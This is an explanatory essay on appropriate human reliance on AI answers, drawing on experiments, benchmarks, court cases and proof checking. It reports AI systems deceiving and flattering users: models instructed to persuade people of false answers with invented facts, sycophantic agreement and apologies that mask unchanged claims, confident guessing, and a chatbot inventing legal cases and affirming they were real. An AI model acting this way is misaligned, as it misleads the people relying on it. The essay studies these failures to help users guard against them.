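For the answer alone, this gives 100% + 60.9% − 107.6%, or 53.3%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Judgments that were correct | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Reasoning text | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% |
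| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% |

The paper's abstract draws a sharper contrast than these figures support. It describes reasoning text and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, and two-sided explanations as the only format that improves how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the reasoning text accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides.

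Even the 2-point rise is doubtful. Elsewhere the paper directly reports slightly different acceptance rates for wrong answers, 54.2% for the answer alone and 54.0% for the reasoning text. By those figures, the reasoning text didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers.

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the two-sided explanation. That would make it the best choice where believing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as is usually the case with drug doses. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The difference between 53.3% and 46.9% therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 20-point benefit to a 7-point harm. The real margin is probably wider, because each person made several of these judgments and many people judged the same problems.

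The main text reports no significance tests. If two-sided explanations really do reduce acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 points, an experiment would need around 200 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. This study had 25 per group, so two-sided explanations are promising but it can't establish that they work. The clearest difference in the data, played down in the abstract, is that people accepted right answers 15 points more often with the reasoning text. Even this difference is only just outside its margin of error.

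Another result casts doubt on judging explanations by how helpful they feel. In 83.0% of cases, people said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the actual reasoning text. But a different model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards, with instructions to argue that the answer was correct, so it wasn't an account of how the first model reached its answer.

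Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, studied explanations of answers to general knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues, the explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also report that Bansal and colleagues found something similar with older AI systems, whose explanations made people more likely to agree whether or not the system was right.

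It makes sense that inconsistencies help. If a chatbot gives the patient a daily limit of 4 grams in one sentence and 3 grams in the next, she knows that at least one figure is wrong, even if she knows nothing about paracetamol. But many wrong explanations are consistent, so she can't count on an inconsistency to alert her. Sources are more widely useful, provided that she notices when a real source doesn't support the claim.

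### Arguments that change minds

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether an AI's arguments could change firmly held beliefs. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

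This is probably the best case for AI arguments as reasons for belief. The model replied to the evidence each participant gave, and a professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 99.2% of them true. Participants got reasons that bore on the conspiracy theory itself and that they could have checked, so they didn't have to take the model's word for the conclusion.

In a 2026 follow-up, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with people who were unsure about them. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to persuade people of the theories.

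In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion and well-chosen instructions increased the models' influence more than making the models larger or tailoring messages to the individual. These methods worked largely by getting the models to supply more information, and where they made the models more persuasive, they also made their claims less accurate.

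This doesn't mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones, since a model that has to produce many facts in a short conversation may run out of good ones. Still, it undermines a natural way of judging arguments. A voter who hears ten specific facts in favour of a policy will usually take them as better evidence than two, but if they come from a model optimised to persuade, the eight extra facts may be the least reliable.

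*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2026 in which language models influenced political opinions as effectively as expert consultants and debaters. It adds that such studies usually measure a single short conversation with an anonymous model, whereas most people use the same few assistants again and again. Repeated use might teach people when to trust an assistant or make them trust it too much.

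Jones and colleagues asked psychology undergraduates 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in most of the experiments. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the student, it defended the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

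In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation persuaded 95% of those whose adviser had been right in all four earlier ones and 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, students got no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

Those fifth conversations were about questions the students were very unsure of. For each of the 420 students in the third experiment, the researchers used the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. This time the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

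| Share persuaded of a wrong answer | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the top row is unlikely to be chance, but the one in the bottom row easily could be. Students paid attention to the adviser's record when they could see it. Without feedback, they couldn't tell a good record from a bad one, and neither can an office worker who has stopped checking her chatbot's answers. Students also trusted the adviser highly from the start, and trusted it less when it turned out to be wrong.

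The adviser's arguments mattered too. In the third experiment, some students saw only a message stating which answer was correct. It persuaded 17% of them of the wrong answer, compared with 42% of the students who had a conversation. Most of the adviser's influence therefore came from the conversation, even though every argument it made in those final conversations was for a false conclusion.

Students could sometimes recognise a better argument. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, which were about questions the students felt sure of, advisers who disagreed with them succeeded 84% of the time when defending a true answer and 57% when defending a false one. On the questions students were least sure about, true answers had no advantage. Arguments seem to lead people towards the truth mainly on subjects they already know something about, which are not usually the subjects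 where they most need advice.

These students all came from one university, and the questions were hard enough that they answered only about half correctly before receiving any advice. Ordinary chatbots also aren't instructed to defend a false answer as persuasively as possible. The experiments measure how far a persuasive model can mislead people, but they provide little evidence about how often an ordinary one does.

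### Whether following the AI is a mistake

Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about their study, Nave describes a good AI system as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". To reach that goal by following only the right answers, users must be able to tell which answers are right. According to Raz's track-record argument, a user who can't tell does best to follow a system that is right more often than she is, even though she will also follow its errors.

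The first puzzle experiment shows how much this matters. Based on its results, the table shows how people would do with chatbots of different accuracy if they consulted and followed the chatbots just as the participants did.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Working alone | Using the chatbot as participants did | Always following the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.8% | 51.3% | 50% |
| 80% | 45.8% | 63.1% | 80% |
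| 95% | 45.8% | 69.0% | 95% |

Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time made people slightly more accurate overall. On these figures, a chatbot helps whenever it is right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, participants' biggest mistake by far would have been ignoring it on nearly half of the puzzles. People would probably behave differently with a better chatbot, so the lower rows are only illustrations. Still, given these figures, it is hard to argue that following 79.8% of wrong answers is foolish in itself.

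A better test of irrationality is whether people keep following a system after they have good evidence against it. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues comes close to this test. An adviser that is normally right 90% of the time would get four independent questions wrong in a row only once in 10,000 tries. Students who had just watched their adviser do this had an excellent reason to stop trusting it, yet it still persuaded 61% of them on the next question. The researchers estimate that around 40% of students would have switched answers by chance because they were so unsure.

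Some of the 61% may have judged the new argument on its merits, since the adviser was right in about half of those final conversations. But the students in this experiment were no easier to persuade of true answers than of false ones, so they can't have judged the arguments very well. This is fairly good evidence that at least some people rely on AI more than they should. The third experiment was more encouraging, because where students had felt sure of their answer, only 21% gave it up for an adviser with the same terrible record.

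People could also be more selective than they usually are. In the first puzzle experiment, participants followed right answers only about 1.16 times as often as wrong ones. With pay and feedback, the ratio was 1.6. For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, being that much more selective would reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong from about 4.3% to 3.2%. That is worth the effort for questions about medicines, but perhaps not for film trivia.

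None of these experiments can show how much harm AI errors do in ordinary use, because they measure how people respond to wrong answers but not how often people see them. If people follow 80% of the wrong answers they see, a chatbot that is right half the time will mislead them on 40 questions in 100, while one that is right 99% of the time will mislead them on fewer than one.

The 80% figure may not hold for more accurate systems either. People who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, and would then follow more than 80% of the wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave used wrong answers that most people find tempting, and ordinary errors may be easier to resist. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people are just as likely to stop suspending judgment when the AI is usually right. If they are, this would often be an improvement, because a correct answer would replace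 "I don't know".

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about half of them. People could also consult any other source, which made the experiment closer to everyday conditions. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. People still accepted wrong answers, and a warmer conversational style made them agree with more of these answers.

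Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some participants checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. This counts against the view that people carefully adjust their reliance to accuracy, because a careful user would mainly check the doubtful answers. However, the participants had little reason to be careful, since they earned £0.10 per question answered, apparently whether or not they got it right.

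Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while those who ran ordinary web searches did not. The researchers had chosen the wrong answers themselves, so a second chatbot was not particularly likely to repeat them. The finding therefore doesn't show that a second chatbot is the best check on the first. To test how well it works when both chatbots may have learned the same mistake, researchers would have to use errors that chatbots make on their own.

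## What responsible reliance asks of a user

The patient has given up ibuprofen tablets because of her kidneys, but her back still hurts. She wonders about an ibuprofen gel, since less of the drug reaches the blood through the skin. If she wants to ask a chatbot, she could follow a procedure like this:

1. Before asking, write down a tentative answer and any facts that might change it.
2. Choose a system that seldom guesses when it doesn't know.
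3. Ask without revealing which answer she hopes for.
4. Check the reply against an independent source if a mistake would cost enough.
5. If she can't check it well enough, suspend judgment.

Checking usually takes the most time, so the procedure is practical only if she can tell when to skip it.

### When a check is worth the time

A check pays when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

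The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. Suppose 4% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a five-minute check catches 80% of the wrong ones. The check then prevents 3.2% of the loss on average, so it is worth making when an error would waste more than 5 ÷ 0.032, or about 156 minutes. An office worker should skip the check if a faulty spreadsheet formula would lose her half an hour, but make it if she would have to redo two days of work.

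Users rarely know the error rate for their own kind of question, but they can often use the size of the possible loss to work out what error rate would make checking worthwhile. If a wrong answer about the gel could put the patient in bed for two weeks, or about 20,000 minutes, checking is worth the time if more than about 1 in 3,200 answers are wrong. She has no evidence that the chatbot is that accurate for people with kidney disease, so she should check.

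The chance of catching an error depends on what the check involves. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how the chatbot Claude, asked to summarise one of Illingworth's papers, reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper didn't study memory, so anyone who opened it would have caught the mistake. But Illingworth now more often finds that a summary claims more than its source does, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. Someone who opens the source and only looks for the right number could easily miss this.

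Illingworth estimates that comparing a figure with its source takes about two minutes and that reading the surrounding material takes perhaps ten. Suppose the two-minute check catches half of the errors and the ten-minute check catches 80%. At a 4% error rate, the short check is worth doing when an error would waste more than 100 minutes. The extra eight minutes catch only another 30% of the errors, so they are worth spending only when an error would waste more than about 11 hours.

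Checks can also lead a user to reject a correct answer. If the five-minute check led users to reject 2% of correct answers, and each rejection did as much harm as believing a wrong answer, the break-even loss would rise from 156 minutes to about 391. Searching the web can even make false claims more convincing. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. The patient would therefore do better to read the gel's leaflet or ask a pharmacist than to search the web and read whatever comes up.

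### Choosing a system that seldom guesses

A user can check a system's answers less often if it leaves questions unanswered instead of getting them wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they do this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as health, law and business.

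Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, but it is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

When a model doesn't answer a question correctly, it has either guessed wrongly or declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate of wrong guesses in these cases at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. If each model answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, so about 28% of its 84 answers would be wrong.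 Gemini 4 Argon would give one or two wrong answers among about 62, or about 3%.

Models differ in how much they know, and this also affects a user. The table uses the firm's published scores for three models and counts partial answers as no answer.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of answers given that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
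| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it didn't get right, or about 57%. That rate is nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but Fable answered so many questions correctly that only 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. It answered 31 more questions correctly than Argon did. On these figures, Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true for drug safety but not for most questions about history.

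Not everyone can choose Gemini 4 Carbon, since Google was offering it only to selected users when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it. The test questions are also harder than most that people ask, and in October the firm removed those that models had come to answer too easily. The share of wrong answers should therefore be lower in everyday use than in the table.

Users also need figures for the exact version they are using. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. Developers' own numbers need particular care. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. Both figures are so far below 51% that OpenAI was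 presumably measuring something else under the same name.

### Asking without revealing a hoped-for answer

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It matters here because a system's agreement is good evidence for a user's belief only if the system would probably have disagreed if the user were wrong.

Suppose the patient asks a neutral question and the chatbot gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether the gel is safe or not. If she starts at even odds, a reply that it is safe makes her 95% confident. Now suppose she writes, "The gel should be fine for me, shouldn't it?" and the chatbot agrees 95% of the time if she is right and 60% of the time if she is wrong. Its agreement should then make her only about 61% confident. Its disagreement would be much better evidence, and should make her about 89% confident that the gel isn't safe, because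 the chatbot would contradict her only 5% of the time if she were right but 40% of the time if she were wrong.

She can test for this by asking twice in separate chats, once as if she expects the gel to be safe and once as if she expects it to be harmful. If the answer changes to match her apparent expectation, neither reply is much evidence about the gel. Leaving her opinion out of the question may not be enough, since Gema and colleagues found that models also tailored answers to leanings they inferred from material such as emails. She would do better to ask in a chat without access to her messages or earlier conversations.

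### Questioning the answer

A user who doubts an answer might object to it and see whether the chatbot changes its answer. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested how models respond to such objections. They put 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history to 14 models, then challenged each answer, correct or not, with prepared objections ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 14 models, also classified all 32,340 replies.

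The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The differences between models didn't follow their general ability, so a user can't assume that a more capable model will keep its original claim.

The tone of a reply was a poor guide to whether the claim had changed. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by praising or agreeing with them, and apologised in 33%. But in 59% of the replies with an apology, the models still made the original claim. Someone who reads "You're right, I apologise" may believe that the chatbot has corrected a mistake when it has only repeated the answer more politely. It is safer to compare the new claim with the original than to rely on the apology.

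If a model changes its claim when a user objects, the user may learn nothing about whether the original claim was right. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the first answers to questions of fact were correct. Suppose a model with that accuracy drops 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones under pressure. When it drops an answer, the chance that the original was right is still 96%.

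Even a much better model would give only limited evidence. If it dropped 5% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, the answers it kept would be right about 98% of the time. Those it dropped would still have been right about 71% of the time, because it had many more right answers to begin with. A reversal would be a good reason to consult another source, but not to believe the opposite.

There is some evidence that models now back down less often than they used to. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and average accuracy fell by 17%. In the newer experiment, models dropped or replaced only about 17% of their claims. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and challenges. The newer one also included only one objection per conversation,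 so a user who keeps objecting might get a different result.

The patient would learn more by adding a fact to her question than by telling the chatbot she doubts its answer. She could ask whether the answer changes for someone with half the normal kidney function, or for someone who uses the gel every day for months. If the chatbot gives the same reply for mild and severe kidney disease, it may not be taking her kidneys into account. She could also ask for the strongest case against its answer, though there is only suggestive evidence that two-sided explanations help people spot errors.

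### Whether a second AI is an independent check

Asking another chatbot takes about a minute, so it is the easiest check for many people. It adds less the more often the two systems make the same mistakes.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 96% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on will be wrong about 0.2% of the time. But if the second chatbot repeats half of the first one's errors, an agreed answer will be wrong about 2.1% of the time. Agreement then cuts the error rate roughly in half, which is useful but far less than a user might expect.

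The second chatbot can still be worth asking, even though the two share many errors. In this example they disagree on 4% of questions, and each is right on half of those, so asking the second would reveal an error by the first on 2% of questions. That is half of the first one's errors. If asking takes one minute, it saves time on average when an error would lose the user more than 50 minutes, leaving aside the time needed to settle disagreements. Picking whichever reply sounds better would gain her nothing, so she needs a different kind of source to settle them.

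Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted another AI were more accurate, but this is only indirect evidence for this check because the researchers had planted the first chatbot's errors. One planted error was that the mosquito *Anopheles* is the single man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths, when the intended answer was a tigress.

To make the second opinion more independent, users should ask the original question again rather than paste in the first chatbot's reply with "Is this right?", which gives the second chatbot an answer to agree with. If both chatbots cite the same leaflet, the user effectively has one source and should open it.

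A second AI is an even weaker judge of questions that have no agreed way to check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. A language model generated the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark contained 92 pairs of proposals, chosen partly because the researchers were strongly confident in their scores. Claude Fable 5 picked the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

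Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than chance. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, which could be mistaken. But if those preferences are roughly right, a verdict from a judge that agrees with them 60% of the time should raise someone's confidence only from 50% to 60%. A person choosing between two research plans, or two careers, would probably get more from the considerations an AI lists than from its verdict.

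### Forming a view first

Someone who writes down an answer before asking an AI can notice when it disagrees and concentrate on checking those answers. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 4% of the time and the patient's own answers are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, the chance that the chatbot is wrong falls to about 1.8%, so a five-minute check that catches 80% of errors is worth doing only if a mistake would be worse than losing about 356 minutes. When they disagree, the chance rises to about 8.9%, and the threshold drops to about 71 minutes.

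This works only if her view rests on some evidence. If she expects the gel to be safe because she wants it to be, she would have written "safe" whatever the truth was, so the chatbot's agreement gives her no more reason to trust its answer than its usual reliability does. Hope can also make her less likely to check the answer. Yazan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people fail to fact-check results that confirm what they already believe.

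When a user knows little about a subject, writing down the relevant facts is probably more useful than writing down a guess. The patient's list might include her kidney disease, her other medicines and how often she would use the gel. The list takes about a minute to write and makes her less likely to forget to mention her kidneys. If she did forget, the chatbot would answer for an average adult and couldn't correct the error by itself.

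Forming a view first offers little protection against a persuasive system. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, every student answered the questions before talking to an AI adviser, and many still gave up correct answers they had felt sure of. The experiments had no comparison group that talked to the adviser first, so they can't show whether committing to an answer helped at all.

### Suspending judgment

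If the leaflet doesn't mention kidney disease, the pharmacy is closed and two chatbots disagree, the patient should suspend judgment about the gel. Lange's conditions for withholding deference, such as a conflicting authority or a claim outside the system's tested domain, can serve as warning signs. Another would be an answer that changed with what she seemed to expect.

She still has to decide what to do about her back. If waiting costs nothing, acting on an answer is worthwhile when:

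chance it is right × gain if it is right > chance it is wrong × loss if it is wrong

Even if she trusted the chatbot's 96% accuracy, she should use the gel tonight only if the harm from a mistake would be less than 24 times the benefit of a comfortable evening. Harm to her kidneys could easily be greater than that, so she should wait until the pharmacy opens. If waiting were dangerous, she would also have to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from a mistake.

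Marcoccia and colleagues found in film-trivia experiments that people struggle to leave a question open once an AI has answered it. A written reminder might help. Illingworth suggests telling the chatbot to mark any claim it can't source as unverified, which would at least keep some doubts visible. But the label comes from the same system as the claim, so the patient shouldn't assume that an unlabelled claim has been checked. She could write "not checked" next to the answer herself.

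### How much of the procedure experiments support

The evidence most directly supports checking, though the results are mixed. According to Yazan and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions found that web searches made people less likely to agree blindly with a chatbot and improved their accuracy. But people with access to the chatbot were still less accurate overall than people without it. In Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, web searches didn't predict higher accuracy, but knowing more about chatbots helped people when the chatbot was wrong. Verification tools can lower trust in false answers, though perhaps only by making people more suspicious in general.

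The evidence for choosing a system that rarely guesses and for asking neutral questions comes from tests of models, not people. These tests are good evidence of how the systems behave, but they don't show that people who follow the advice end up with more accurate beliefs, because those people might respond to "I don't know" by switching to a chatbot that guesses more.

Only argument supports forming a view first and deliberately suspending judgment, at least as ways of using AI better. The checking rule is arithmetic, so it needs no experimental support, but it's unclear whether people can estimate its inputs well enough to benefit from it.

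### Whether so much care cancels the benefit

People have told Illingworth that checking cancels out the time AI saved them, and Illingworth responds by asking whether their reputation isn't worth that time. That is a fair reply to someone about to publish a statistic, but most answers don't affect anyone's reputation. Checking everything isn't realistic either. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

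The checking rule is a better reply because people who follow it skip most checks. Suppose an office worker asks 20 questions in a day and saves ten minutes on each, or 200 minutes in all. She would lose half an hour to an error on any of 18 questions, and several days to an error on either of the other two. At a 4% error rate, five-minute checks on the 18 minor answers would take 90 minutes and prevent about 17 minutes of losses on average. Under the rule, she would check only the two important answers, which would take ten minutes and leave her most of the time she saved.

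She could decide once to always check figures that go to clients and never check suggestions for wording an email, so that she doesn't have to do this arithmetic 20 times a day. Checking too much is also a mistake. Some participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

The objection does succeed where checking an answer takes as long as finding it without AI. The patient should ask the pharmacist about the gel anyway, so the chatbot has saved her no time. It may still have improved that conversation if it prompted her to mention how bad her kidney disease is and how often she plans to use the gel.

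## What responsible reliance asks of institutions

The patient can ask a pharmacist about the gel, but neither of them can find out how often her chatbot is wrong about people with kidney disease. Somebody would have to ask it hundreds of such questions, have experts grade the answers, and repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. A hospital or a regulator could do that on behalf of everyone who uses the system.

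Even a small group can check a chatbot's answers faster than one person can. An office worker who checks five answers a month would need five years to check 300. If 50 colleagues who use the same chatbot for the same kind of work each check six answers in a month, they will have 300 results, provided that somebody collects them.

Institutions can also hold a named person responsible for an output and maintain competing sources so that someone can object. Different fields emphasize different safeguards. Medicine relies mainly on trials, courts on a lawyer's duty, and mathematics on proof. AI systems now contribute to all three fields.

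### A trial and a single scan

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with a procedure in which an AI system sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women; 53,043 got the AI-supported procedure and 52,872 got the usual one, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

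Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were "interval cancers", which doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer. The table converts these results into rates, some of which are approximate.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
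| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | 15 | 15 |

With AI, screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Chance may explain some of this difference. If it doesn't, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI, and some might never have caused symptoms. The fall in interval cancers could also be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the AI-supported procedure was at most 20% worse on this measure, and their 95% confidence interval runs from 35% better to 18% worse.

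The trial's 80.5% figure is the share of women with cancer whose cancer the procedure found. It isn't the chance that a woman has cancer when a radiologist sees that the AI has marked a suspicious area on her scan. About 30% of the women the procedure flagged had cancer (6.4 of every 21), and about 1 in 630 of those it cleared turned out to have an interval cancer.

Even these figures describe the whole procedure, including the radiologists' decisions, not the AI's marks alone. They justify using the procedure and give a reasonable starting point for a typical woman in screening. But what the radiologist knows about a particular woman can change the odds a great deal. If she has just found a lump, the system's low risk score is a poor reason to send her home, because the score was calculated without that information.

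The evidence also comes from tests of only one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The trial enrolled participants in 2021 and 2022, so a hospital that buys the product now will probably get a later version. The hospital could run that version on stored scans with known outcomes, which would test the software's marks but not how radiologists respond to them.

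No radiologist could have learned the trial's result from experience. If a radiologist read 5,000 scans a year, about eight interval cancers would follow with AI and nine without. Those cancers are diagnosed months later, perhaps at another hospital.

### A lawyer's signature

A judge who reads a brief relies on the lawyer who signed it to have read the cases it cites. Language models have made it easy to file a brief without reading them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about filings with material that AI invented, usually citations. The database had passed 500 cases by late 2025 and has grown since. It includes only filings that somebody caught, so it doesn't show what share of briefs contain invented cases.

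The best-known American judgment is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented six cases. When he asked it whether one of them was real, it replied that it was. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers stood by the cases after the court questioned them. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

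The High Court of England and Wales went further in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). In one of the two cases it heard together, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even when somebody else did the research. It added that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure this, since guidance alone had not been enough.

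A duty of this kind supports a judge's belief only as far as it gets lawyers to check what they file. LoDuca vouched for the filing, as Sparrow and Flenady's account of the testimony gap requires, but six of the cases it cited didn't exist. Penalties help by making lawyers more likely to do some reading before they sign. But Avianca's lawyers, who had every reason to look for weaknesses, were the ones who reported that they couldn't find the cases. Someone whose opponent has no lawyer could more easily get an invented case past the court.

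Courts could take over part of the checking by looking up every citation when a brief arrives. That would catch invented cases, but someone would still have to read the real ones to see whether they support the argument.

### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes do without the author's good name altogether. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that the proof follows by the rules of logic from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict ways to use it:

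1. Build the project and see whether the kernel accepts the proof.
2. List the axioms the proof depends on. There should be none beyond Lean's three standard ones. An extra one called `sorryAx` means that somebody left a gap.
3. Run the stored proof through the kernel again, which catches code that slipped a theorem past it.
4. Use a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate file, and the tool checks that the submitted proof has exactly that statement and the same definitions. It can also run the proof through several kernels that different people wrote.

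The first three checks assume, to varying degrees, that the people who wrote the libraries the proof imports were honest. Only comparator is meant to withstand an author who is trying to cheat. The manual therefore recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI proofs.

OpenAI's result of November 24, 2026 on the Fourier transform is a good example of what the checks leave to people. The Fourier transform turns *N* samples of a signal into the strengths of the frequencies in it. Since 1965, engineers have computed it with the fast Fourier transform (FFT) in about *N* log *N* operations. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI proved the minimum in the standard theoretical model is about *N* × √(log *N*). More exactly, the transform needs at least a constant times that many operations, and *N* × (log *N*)<sup>½ + ε</sup>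 are enough for any ε above zero.

The theorem's meaning depends largely on how the Lean file defines "operations" and "standard model", so a person has to read those definitions. In OpenAI's file, a circuit consists of gates, each gate forms a weighted sum of *two* earlier values, and the operation count is the smallest number of gates that computes the transform exactly. If the file had instead let a gate sum any number of values, *N* gates would be enough, because each of the *N* outputs is a weighted sum of the inputs. Lean would accept a proof of that, and the theorem would be true but of no interest to anyone who wanted to know whether the FFT can be beaten.

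A misleading name is just as easy to miss. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Someone could also redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Institutions can provide part of the remedy. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, have checked its statements of several famous problems so that others don't each have to.

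Within a day of the Fourier result, a blogger, Ikesan, had rebuilt the proof on an Apple computer in about four hours. According to Maier, Ikesan found no gaps or extra axioms, and all 241 relevant definitions and statements matched. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the check rejected it, as it should. This run used only Lean's standard kernel. For *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself ran the proof of a companion result on matrix multiplication through two kernels, one written in C++ and the other in Rust. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in the other, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two chatbots that learned from the same web pages.

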